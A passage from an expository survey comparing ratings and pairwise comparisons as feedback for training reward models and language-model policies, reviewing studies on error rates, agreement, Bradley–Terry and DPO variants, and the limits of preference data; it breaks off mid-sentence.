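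A later version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), revised some of the figures. Direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons derived from numbers on six of the seven tasks. The difference was largest for the areas of circles, where 6% of direct comparisons were wrong, compared with 17% of derived ones.

Workers who compared also finished sooner on every task. For example, they took 31 seconds to judge the ages of people in ten photographs, while those who rated took 70. But the numbers of answers listed in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) imply that the first group made five comparisons and the second gave ten ages, so the shorter time doesn't mean that a comparison is quicker than a rating. The last two columns below show the median times divided by the number of judgements.

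| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, from numbers | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 79.0 | 65.6 |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 50.2 | 34.2 |

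(The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their error figures show how often workers disagreed with each other.)

Making a single comparison took about as long as giving a single number, or longer, as in the study of rating-based reinforcement learning. Comparing is faster per item only because each judgement covers two items, and it gives less information. Comparing ten photographs in five separate pairs gives five results and no link between the pairs, while estimating an age for each photograph puts all 45 possible pairs in order, though with more errors.

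To measure the effect on the final estimates, the researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the values of all the items, which was possible for three tasks. Comparisons gave the better order on all three, even though the workers who compared items had made half as many judgements. The mean squared error of the estimated values was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with numbers for distances, 0.44 and 0.51 for piano notes, and 0.36 and 0.35 for spelling mistakes. The two formats also had the most similar error rates on spelling.

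Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a trial before choosing a format. A developer collects a few comparisons and a few ratings on items with known answers, measures the errors in each, and uses comparisons if their error is low enough. In Shah and colleagues' analysis, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of items or judgements. This trial is difficult to apply to AI feedback because many of the tasks for which developers need people have no known answers.

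### Why agreement rates are hard to compare

When there are no correct answers, researchers usually measure how often people agree. However, five people have more ways to disagree when choosing among five grades than among "A", "B" and "tie". *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this affects measured agreement. Fifteen experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition. They first graded every painting from 1 to 5, with reference paintings to illustrate the grades. After two days' rest, they compared the paintings in pairs.

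| Measure of agreement | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts give the same answer | 42.4% of pairs | 5.7% of paintings |
| All five agree on a pair, after turning grades into comparisons | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Agreement on a pair beyond chance (1 is perfect) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Agreement between whole rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In the first row, comparisons seem more than seven times as consistent as ratings. The ratio falls to about 1.5 when both formats cover the same pairs, and to 1.2 after allowing for chance.

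The last row needs a different correction. For each quality, an expert's ranking of 50 paintings came from either 50 ratings or 612 comparisons, and random errors largely cancel out over that many comparisons. The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about seven. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the advantage of comparisons comes from the format itself. The figures for single pairs support this better than the rankings do, because no averaging is involved. But the experts compared the paintings after rating them, and already knowing the paintings may have helped a little.

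The number of comparisons a developer needs affects the cost more than the time each one takes. In Zhao and colleagues' study, experts took a median of 12 to 46 seconds, depending on the expert, to grade a painting on all five qualities, and 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair. Grading 50 paintings takes 50 gradings, but the same paintings form 1,225 pairs, half of which were used in the study.

Agreement "within one point" can also overstate how consistently people rate. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people graded the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale, and two people's grades fell within one point of each other 78% to 84% of the time. Two people picking at random from the top three grades would do so 78% of the time. Repeat grades are more telling. When people saw the same pair again in reverse order, they gave exactly the same grade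 in 16 to 19 of 24 cases.

The agreement rate for comparisons depends on how similar the paired items are. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests AI systems that rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. When more than one person judged a pair, they agreed only 59.1% of the time. An automated judge agreed with people's choices in 72.4% of cases overall, but in only 46.7% of the cases where the scores it gave the two items were closest. A researcher can therefore raise the agreement rate by choosing pairs with larger differences.

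*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) had eight people rate and compare captions for images. Comparing was faster than rating. It was also more consistent, even though the study left out pairs with tied ratings when it turned ratings into comparisons. This probably favoured the ratings, since ties tend to occur on pairs that are close in quality.

### When the two formats disagree

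People may also reach different verdicts when they rate answers than when they compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* with 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs, choosing the better answer or "equal". Four workers judged each item. The researchers combined three of the four judgements, converted the ratings into preferences, and checked these against the direct choices. They also had an AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, judge 42,000 pairs in both formats.

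The formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for the AI model. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) Most of the disagreements involved a tie in one format:

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Equal in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Equal in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

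Ties were common in the ratings because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left few grades to separate them. Counting only pairs with a winner in both formats raises the agreement between people's ratings and choices from 41% to 66%, which is still not far above the 50% expected by chance.

People's direct choices contradicted their ratings more often when the two grades were close. Among pairs with different grades, the average gap was 1.58 points when the direct choice favored the higher-rated item and 1.28 when it favored the lower-rated one.

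Part of the disagreement must also come from using different people for each format. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement on comparisons by checking a fourth worker's choice against the majority of the other three. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point whenever exactly one side said "equal". The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between the ratings and the comparisons, so changing the format affected the verdicts about as much as changing the person did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second combines three people's judgements on both sides, which should have reduced the noise. Neither figure is high, since random verdicts in the same proportions would score about 56%.

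For ratings, the fourth worker's rating differed from the rounded average of the other three by a mean of 1.08 points. These numbers don't show whether a difference of 1.08 points is better or worse agreement than 62.7%.

Some workers' explanations suggest that the format can change what people look for. In one case, the model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules, and neither answer contained a blank. Workers who saw one answer at a time checked it against the rules. They rated the first answer 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. Yet two of the three workers who saw both answers preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison".

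In a further test, judges saw both answers together but graded each from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between them. The preferences implied by these grades differed from those implied by separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Ties probably inflate this figure too, but it suggests that seeing the alternative can change a verdict even when judges only give grades.

### Evaluations that favour their own format

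Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using only GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback because there was too little human feedback. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the best one. People judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, again using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate.

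| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each format favoured the reward model trained on the same format. But the 0.7-point difference in the second row is much too small to count as evidence, since a win rate on 553 instructions has a standard error of about two points. The human judgements suggest that the comparison-trained model had an advantage when people compared responses but not when they rated them.

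The reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. In a repeat with a different network as the reward model, training on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge gave ratings and lost by 43.9% to 47.3% when the judge made comparisons. The pattern remained after the researchers converted the ratings into preferences and used the same loss for both reward models, so the difference in training method doesn't explain it. However, the same AI model gave both the training feedback and the evaluation, so each reward model may have learned that judge's habits in one format. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same judge and format could mistake learning those habits for a general improvement.

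## When comparisons train a better learner than scores

A developer who needs human judgements can ask for ratings or comparisons. Comparisons can help because people may make smaller errors when they compare. A developer who already has scores can train the reward model to match either each score or the differences between scores. Matching the differences can also help, but only by improving how well the reward model learns from the existing scores.

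### When ratings distort the true values

Ji and colleagues analyse the choice between ratings and comparisons mathematically. In their model, a person's rating of an answer depends on the answer's true value, r, and on random noise. The average rating, h(r), always rises with r, so better answers get higher ratings on average, but the ratings can compress parts of the scale.

For the rater with strong opinions, h(r) = r². True values of 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.04 and 0.09, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05. If the noise stays the same size, detecting the smaller gap takes four times as many ratings, because the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of ratings. The same distortion helps at the top of the scale, where values of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.64 and 0.81 and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.17.

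The problem is worst near zero, where a true value of d is rated as d². The average of n ratings has an error of roughly 1/√n, so the learner can detect a value only if d² exceeds that error, or d exceeds about 1/n^(1/4). Halving the policy's shortfall then takes 16 times as many ratings, rather than the four times needed without distortion. This slow rate holds only if ratings of low values are as noisy as ratings of high ones. In the paper's example, the noise shrinks with the rating, so a learner that simply compared average ratings could still tell low values apart.

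Ratings can also fail when the data cover some answers poorly. A cautious learner subtracts a penalty from the average rating of any answer that has few ratings, then picks the answer with the highest result. Ji and colleagues prove that this method can keep failing no matter how many ratings there are, if very large rating errors are more common than under a bell curve. In their example, the number of possible answers is the square of the number of ratings. Most bad answers then have no rating, but a huge error may well have inflated the rating of one that was rated only once. A penalty that fits the exact distribution of the errors solves the problem, but developers rarely know that distribution.

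For comparisons, the analysis assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the undistorted true values. The guaranteed limit on the policy's shortfall then falls as 1/√n, but it also contains a factor that can be very large. With ten prompts, ten answers to each and values between 0 and 1, the factor is about 22,000. Real performance could be far better than this limit, but the guarantee is little help in estimating how many comparisons a developer needs.

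### When comparisons share the distortion

So far, only the ratings have been distorted, which explains much of the advantage of comparisons. Ji and colleagues therefore also consider people whose choices depend on the distorted value h(r) instead of r. For two answers and ordinary noise, they find that ratings then need fewer samples than comparisons unless the noise is extreme.

Suppose the distorted values are 0.04 and 0.09. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better answer only 51.2% of the time, so a majority vote needs about 4,300 comparisons to be right with 95% probability. If random errors in the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 390 ratings are enough. Ji and colleagues prove that ratings work better than comparisons whenever this standard deviation is at most 2, on a scale from 0 to 1. For small gaps, a direct calculation puts the limit nearer to 1, but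 even errors of that size would be about as large as the whole scale.

These assumptions put comparisons at a disadvantage, though. With values between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that people prefer the best possible answer to the worst possible one only 73% of the time, and most judges would surely do better. The theorem therefore shows only that comparisons have no automatic advantage, not that ratings are better in practice. If comparisons work better, people must make smaller errors when comparing than when rating. Ji and colleagues infer this from the practical success of comparisons, and the experiments with crowd workers and art experts mostly support their inference for single judgements.

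### Learning from exact scores

Comparisons have also worked better than scores in a test without human error, so human error can't be the whole explanation. Christiano and colleagues had a program report the exact total reward of each video clip, and trained a reward model to predict these totals by regression. They compared it with their usual reward model, which was trained only on which of two clips had the higher total. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, even though a comparison contains less information than two exact totals. On Atari games, the two methods often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better.

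They think the likely reason is the scale of the rewards. Suppose a robot that can barely move earns 1 in a clip, and a skilled one earns 100. Predicting 90 for the skilled robot adds 100 to the squared error, while predicting 2 for the other adds only 1, although that prediction is twice the true value. The largest totals therefore dominate the regression loss. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient from each pair with respect to the scores has a fixed upper limit, however far apart the two totals are.

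The Atari rewards were already clipped, so regression had to predict little more than their sign, and this difficulty disappeared. Clipping wouldn't have suited the robot tasks, where the size of a reward matters as well as its sign, but a developer could rescale the totals before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that raw totals are poor training targets, but much weaker evidence that comparisons beat well-scaled scores.

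### Removing what depends only on the prompt

Comparing scores doesn't have to mean throwing away their size. Lee and colleagues study a method that keeps it. Let s be the observed score of an answer and f the reward model's prediction. Ordinary regression minimizes the squared error for each answer, while regression on differences minimizes

((f_A − f_B) − (s_A − s_B))²

for pairs of answers to the same prompt. The feedback is then relative but still cardinal, like the amounts of money that Whitfill and Slocum collected.

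Lee and colleagues assume that a score is the sum of the answer's own value, a term that depends only on the prompt, and noise. The prompt term could arise because answers to easy questions generally score higher. Subtracting two scores for the same prompt cancels it. For example, suppose a reward model sees only the length of an answer and has these four scores to learn from:

| Question | Length in pages | Score |
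|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 8 |
| Easy | 2 | 9 |
| Hard | 3 | 2 |
| Hard | 4 | 3 |

For each question, the score rises by one point per page. But the best straight line through all four scores falls by 2.2 points per page, because the hard question has both longer answers and lower scores. A reward model that learned this line would pick the worse answer to each question. Regression on the differences between answers to the same question gives the correct slope of +1.

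More data of the same kind wouldn't help ordinary regression here, because the mistake doesn't come from noise. A reward model that could detect hard questions would avoid it, so training on score differences helps less when the network can represent the prompt term well. Subtracting one score from the other also removes the rater's severity, as long as the same person scored both answers.

The developer can get the same result as training on every pair, without forming the pairs, by subtracting each prompt's mean from the scores and from the predictions, then doing ordinary regression. With 512 answers to a prompt, this replaces 130,816 pairs with 512 subtractions. The prompt term wouldn't have affected GRPO anyway, but training on differences means the reward model doesn't have to learn it.

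### When subtraction removes too much

Regression on differences discards useful evidence if the prompt term is small. Suppose a language model cites sources in nearly all its answers about medicine and in almost none about cooking. If scores can be compared across the two subjects, higher scores for medicine are evidence that citing sources helps. Regression on differences ignores this evidence and estimates the effect of citing sources only from the few prompts where some answers cite them and others don't, so its estimate varies more from one dataset to another.

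Lee and colleagues simulated this situation with 200 prompts and eight scored answers to each. One feature determined an answer's value, and it was nearly always the same across answers to the same prompt. If the less common version of the feature appears 2% of the time, only about 15% of prompts have answers with both versions. Without a prompt term, ordinary regression chose better answers than regression on differences in all eight datasets, at every non-zero frequency they tried. With the frequency fixed at 2%, regression on differences chose better answers once the prompt term was large enough.

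They also tested both methods on text. A small Llama model wrote 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models scored them. For each method, they trained a simple linear scorer on 800 prompts and used it to choose answers to the other 200. They measured regret, which is the gap between the chosen answer's score and the best available score. With 64 or more scored answers per training prompt, training on differences gave significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512 answers, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

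Few developers have 64 human ratings for every prompt, so this advantage matters more for scores from programs or AI models. The scorers were also linear functions of a fixed summary of the text. A full network might learn the prompt term more easily and gain less from removing it. In a further experiment on maths problems, Lee and colleagues turned the scores into plain preferences. Training on these preferences gave more correct final answers than ordinary regression, with both a linear scorer and a small neural network.

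### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

We can't learn much from these results about which judgements to collect from people, because programs produced the scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats using human judgements of the same answers. The team, mostly from NVIDIA, had three to five people judge each pair of answers. Each person first rated both answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

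The two formats agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. This agreement was much closer than Bansal and colleagues found, probably because the same people gave both judgements with both answers in view. Still, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, people consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons can therefore distinguish between answers that get the same rating on a five-point scale.

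The researchers trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. They tried three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. One ignores the strength of the preference, and another adds the margin that Meta used for Llama 2. The third, which they call scaled Bradley–Terry, multiplies the loss by the strength m:

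−m × ln σ(r_winner − r_loser)

m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. If, in otherwise similar cases, A wins by "much better" as often as it loses by "slightly better", training converges to a 75% preference for A instead of 50%. The score gap then reflects strength as well as frequency, but this relies on "much better" being exactly three times as strong as "slightly better".

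| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry on ratings turned into pairs | 92.9% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry on preferences | 93.7% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, then regression | 92.2% |

The best single-format methods scored 93.0% and 92.7%, a difference too small to show which is better. With 2,985 tasks, a score of 93% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues also picked the best of several saved versions of each reward model by its RewardBench score, which makes small differences even less reliable. They conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in it, including the strength of a preference.

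Cleaning the data mattered at least as much. They had dropped pairs on which people disagreed strongly and pairs whose average preference was close to zero. Putting the strongly disputed pairs back lowered the best result from 93.7% to 92.7%. Using all the judgements of each pair, instead of the three most similar, lowered it further to 92.3%. The cleaning also left the Bradley–Terry models with fewer pairs to learn from, so the comparison wasn't perfectly matched.

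Preferences had a clearer advantage when the researchers trained a policy directly with DPO. They used either the collected preferences or pairs made from the helpfulness ratings, and AI judges evaluated the results:

| Benchmark | How the AI judge evaluates | DPO on preferences | DPO on ratings turned into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compares with another model's answer | 40.4% | 32.6% |
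| Arena Hard | Compares with another model's answer | 52.8% | 47.7% |
| MT Bench | Rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 8.66 | 8.61 |

The advantage is large on the two benchmarks that use comparisons and almost disappears on the one that uses ratings. This resembles Bansal and colleagues' finding that models do better when they are evaluated with the same kind of feedback they were trained on, although the benchmarks here also differ in their questions. Turning ratings into pairs also discards some of their information, so this test doesn't show the best that ratings can do.

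The choice of training algorithm made a much bigger difference. The researchers trained one policy, which initially scored 55.7% on Arena Hard, against their best reward model in two ways. PPO raised the score to 58.6%. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method that compared each answer with three others to the same prompt, raised it to 85.0%. The policy trained with REINFORCE also wrote answers about a fifth longer than the one trained with PPO.

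Apart from accuracy, a developer might prefer the regression model because its scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and each level has a meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for 3. The developer can therefore discard all training examples that score below a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold wouldn't work with the best combined model, whose scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one.

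### Six kinds of feedback for simulated robots

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, made a broader comparison on ten simulated tasks, including walking robots and driving. A program produced six kinds of feedback from the true reward and from expert policies:

- ratings of clips from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two clips
- demonstrations of expert behaviour
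- corrections, which pair a clip with a better one from the same starting point
- descriptions, which give an average reward to a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

For each task, Metz and colleagues trained the reward models on 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or on 10,000 groups, and they repeated the experiment with five different sets of feedback. Across the tasks, other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons between clips. The two types based on groups generally did best, though demonstrations did best for the snake-like Swimmer robot.

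The success of descriptions is understandable, because they give the reward model the average reward of a single step, whereas a clip rating covers up to 50 steps and the model has to infer which of them earned the reward. People would find it hard to judge 10,000 abstract groups of situations, so the results for ratings are more relevant to practice. Dividing the range of returns into ten equal intervals gives the regression targets a fixed scale, which avoids the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues suspected. With simulated ratings, R4 also did well against preference methods, so the weakness of raw totals on robots doesn't seem to extend to all absolute feedback.

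A reward model that closely matched the true reward didn't always train a good policy. For the four-legged Ant, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the policies trained on them performed much worse than the expert. For a human-shaped robot, the correlation was lower, but the policies performed nearly as well as the expert. Correlation on a fixed set of clips is therefore a poor basis for choosing between ratings and comparisons.

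Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the feedback. The accuracy of reward models trained on ratings and comparisons fell more than that of reward models trained on descriptions. The policies often still performed well, and moderate noise sometimes improved them. But the researchers added similar amounts of noise to every type of feedback, so the experiment doesn't test the main argument for collecting comparisons, which is that people make smaller errors when they compare.

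### Learning from both at once

Since ratings and comparisons contain partly different information, a developer may want to use both. In the NVIDIA experiment, this worked only when regression on the ratings came before training on the preferences. Regression gave the reward model scores between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings, and the preferences then refined them. In the opposite order, regression started with scores as low as −35 and had to bring them back into that range. Replacing the second stage's preferences with pairs made from the ratings brought no gain over regression alone, which suggests that the improvement came from new information in the preferences and not from extra training.

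Wang and colleagues improved the combined model further, from 93.7% to 94.1%, by extrapolation. They enlarged the change in the network's settings between the regression stage and the final model by 52%. They chose this size after trying nearly 30, so the extra 0.4 points are weak evidence that the method would help elsewhere.

Another approach is to train separate reward models and average their predictions. The predictions first need a common scale, because a model trained on comparisons can produce a much wider spread of scores than one trained on ratings. Metz and colleagues averaged all six of their reward models. The combination matched the best single type of feedback for the running robot Cheetah, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than the single types did on average. In an earlier trial on Cheetah, every pair of types that left out corrections did better than either type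 alone. Adding a poor source of feedback can evidently cancel the benefit of combining good ones.

Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed a more general method in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). It treats every piece of feedback as a noisy choice that depends on the person's true reward, then updates the probability of each candidate reward. Suppose a teacher cares mainly about either accuracy or style, with even starting odds. The teacher prefers essay A to another essay, a choice with probability 0.8 if accuracy matters most and 0.4 if style does. The teacher also gives A a 6, a rating with probability 0.3 if accuracy matters most and 0.1 if style does. The comparison doubles the odds in favour of accuracy and the rating triples them, so the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

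Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the two judgements are independent. If the teacher's general impression of the essay influenced both, the method counts the same evidence twice. Ratings and preferences agree closely in the NVIDIA data, so this is a realistic concern.

A learner can also learn from which type of feedback a person chooses to give. In one of the paper's examples, a person watching a robot near lava can either correct its path or switch it off. A learner that considered why the person chose one over the other could rule out more candidate rewards than a learner that ignored the choice. If people pick the type of feedback at random, the two learners do equally well.

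Scores and comparisons can also train a policy without a separate reward model. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, use the policy's own probabilities to predict which of two actions a judge prefers:

P(A beats B) = π(A)^α / (π(A)^α + π(B)^α)

With α = 1, a policy that takes action A 20% of the time and B 10% of the time predicts that A wins two times out of three. Training then makes the preferred action more likely. The comparisons can come from people. If numerical rewards are available, the learner can also make its own by predicting the return of two actions and marking the one with the higher return as the winner.

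On six control tasks, this method did as well as or better than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from numerical rewards and encourages varied behaviour, and its training was more stable. Khorasani and colleagues also prove that their method reaches the same policy as soft actor-critic if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. However, the comparisons the learner makes for itself don't follow that model, because it always chooses the action with the higher predicted return. The proof therefore doesn't fully explain why these comparisons worked well.

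## What comparisons leave out

Comparisons show which answer is better but not how much the difference matters. This would be true even if people never made a mistake, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't change it. When a policy improves some answers and makes others worse, a developer needs to know how much each change matters to tell whether the policy is better overall.

### The same comparisons, opposite choices

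Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two language models and three prompts. On one prompt, model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes, an improvement worth 100. On the other two, B has slightly better spelling or style, worth 0.2 on each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 in total.

They also prove that no training algorithm can always find the best policy from comparisons alone. With numbers added for illustration, the proof runs as follows:

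1. Two policies differ on only two prompts. One gives better medical advice, and the other writes a better greeting.
2. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but not on how much each prompt matters. One values the better advice at 100 and the better greeting at 0.2, and so prefers the first policy. The other, who is building an app for greeting cards, values them at 0.1 and 0.2, and so prefers the second.
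3. The two developers give identical comparisons, however many they make.
4. An algorithm that sees only comparisons must therefore choose the same policy for both, which is the wrong one for one of them.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because each developer would then get the wrong policy half the time.

Whitfill and Slocum also show that knowing the differences in value between answers to the same prompt is enough to determine which policy is best, provided that the differences are measured on the same scale for every prompt. The developer doesn't need to know how good any answer is in absolute terms, because adding the same amount to the value of every answer to one prompt never changes which policy is best. Feedback that is both relative and cardinal, such as an amount of money for each improvement, can supply these differences.

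### Putting a price on an improvement

To collect these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of labelling. The labellers valued the better answer in over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. In some cases, they used a reference improvement with a value of 1 as the unit instead of money. They reported that stating an amount made each judgement take roughly 6% to 10% longer.

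Some people name higher prices than others, so the researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This correction relies on everyone having judged similar batches. Only one person judged each pair in the training data, so individual errors could not average out within a pair. On a small separate set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. This is unsurprising, since only the first model had seen any amounts, but it shows that the amounts were not pure noise. The researchers also found that the amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than a logistic curve would, and took this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. That evidence is weak, because Bradley–Terry describes how choices about a single pair vary, not how importance varies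 between pairs.

### Three tests of training on amounts

Whitfill and Slocum compared DPO with a cardinal version, CDPO. Both use the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for two answers. DPO widens the gap in favour of the winner, while CDPO minimizes the squared difference between the gap and the stated amount.

For the first test, the researchers made two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which whole model they preferred. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Either choice counted as right when a labeller had no preference. This is the most direct test of the theory, and it shows that plain comparisons were usually enough. The researchers had tried several designs in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising, so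 CDPO's advantage may be somewhat inflated.

The second test used a reward model's scores in place of human judgments and treated them as the true values. The researchers had made this reward model by further training an existing one on their own dataset. CDPO learned from the exact gap between two scores, while DPO learned only from which score was higher. On a scale where the starting model scores zero, the policy trained with CDPO scored 50% higher than the one trained with DPO. After 2,000 training steps, the CDPO policy already scored higher than the DPO policy did after 14,000. The gaps contained no human error, so the result shows how much CDPO would help if the gaps were known perfectly.

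The third test used the labellers' amounts to train a language model with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a new pair as the labeller did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to an AI judge | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
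| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on important pairs and worse on matters of style, which fits the theory. But guessing would rank half the pairs correctly, so neither method had learned much about the labellers' choices. The results also depended heavily on how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. With a weaker constraint, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while with a stronger one both fell to 34%. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55% more often than DPO, but both models lost nearly every time. The two scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

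Whitfill and Slocum defend hypothetical prices by citing economic research in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly. But people have far more practice pricing ordinary goods than pricing an improvement in a paragraph's clarity.

### Prompts as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* by comparing training to an election. They assume that a pretrained language model already has a set of strategies for answering, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for each prompt. The prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. Each voter ranks the candidates by how well they answer that prompt.

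In the paper's simplest case, the model can't tell three prompts apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The table uses convenient values for this case.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The last column applies the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point on each ballot for every rival it beats. A wins the count, although C has the highest total value. C is nearly as good as the best answer on every prompt, but is never the best. A majority vote would also choose A over C, since A beats C on two of the three prompts.

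Training a reward model produces the same mistake. Bradley–Terry training sets the scores so that each strategy's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If every pair appears equally often, strategies with more wins get higher scores, so the ranking matches the Borda count. Here the scores are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B.

Researchers measure such losses by distortion, the value of the best available choice divided by the value of the method's choice. Here it is 2.7/2, or 1.35. Zhao and colleagues prove that for every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there are values for which the distortion is far worse. If there are many more prompts than the model can tell apart, the worst case grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, so a hundred times as many strategies makes the lower bound ten times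 as high. The bound holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons during training. They prove this by dividing the prompts into groups that the model can't tell apart, then choosing values so that each group needs a different strategy.

### Why careful reasoning may lose

C resembles a cautious way of solving problems. A model that often stops to check its earlier steps will catch some mistakes, but its answers are longer, and the checking doesn't help on easy problems.

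Suppose a direct and a cautious strategy solve the same 80 of 100 problems, and people slightly prefer the direct strategy's solutions because they are shorter. Only the cautious strategy solves the remaining 20. The direct strategy wins the comparisons 80 to 20. But if a right answer is worth 1 point and brevity 0.05, the cautious strategy gains 20 points on the problems only it solves and loses only 4 on the other 80.

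Zhao and colleagues looked for this bias with 50 reasoning and maths questions. For each question, they gave the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked it to choose as a human annotator might. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, under both detailed and minimal instructions. Because both answers were always correct, the test leaves out problems where caution helps. The result supports the first half of the argument, that judges penalize unnecessary checking, but doesn't show that the penalty outweighs the benefit in real training data.

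Developers could tell annotators not to penalize backtracking, but this kind of instruction only works for useful habits the developers already know about. They could also tell annotators to call a tie unless one answer is much better. That would remove the narrow wins answers get for being shorter, but also most of the information about small improvements.

### When people disagree

So far, the comparisons could all have come from one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the loss that arises when people want different things. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and compares answers by the Bradley–Terry formula:

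P(A beats B) = σ(k(u_A − u_B))

Here u is the person's own value for an answer, and a larger k means that people choose more consistently.

Let k be 5, and suppose that 20% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. People in the small group choose A 99.3% of the time. People in the large group care so little that they still choose A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins 50.1% of comparisons, nearly a tie, even though its average value is 0.20 and B's is 0.08.

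If there are many answers like B, all of them appear equally good, and an algorithm can only guess which one is A. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

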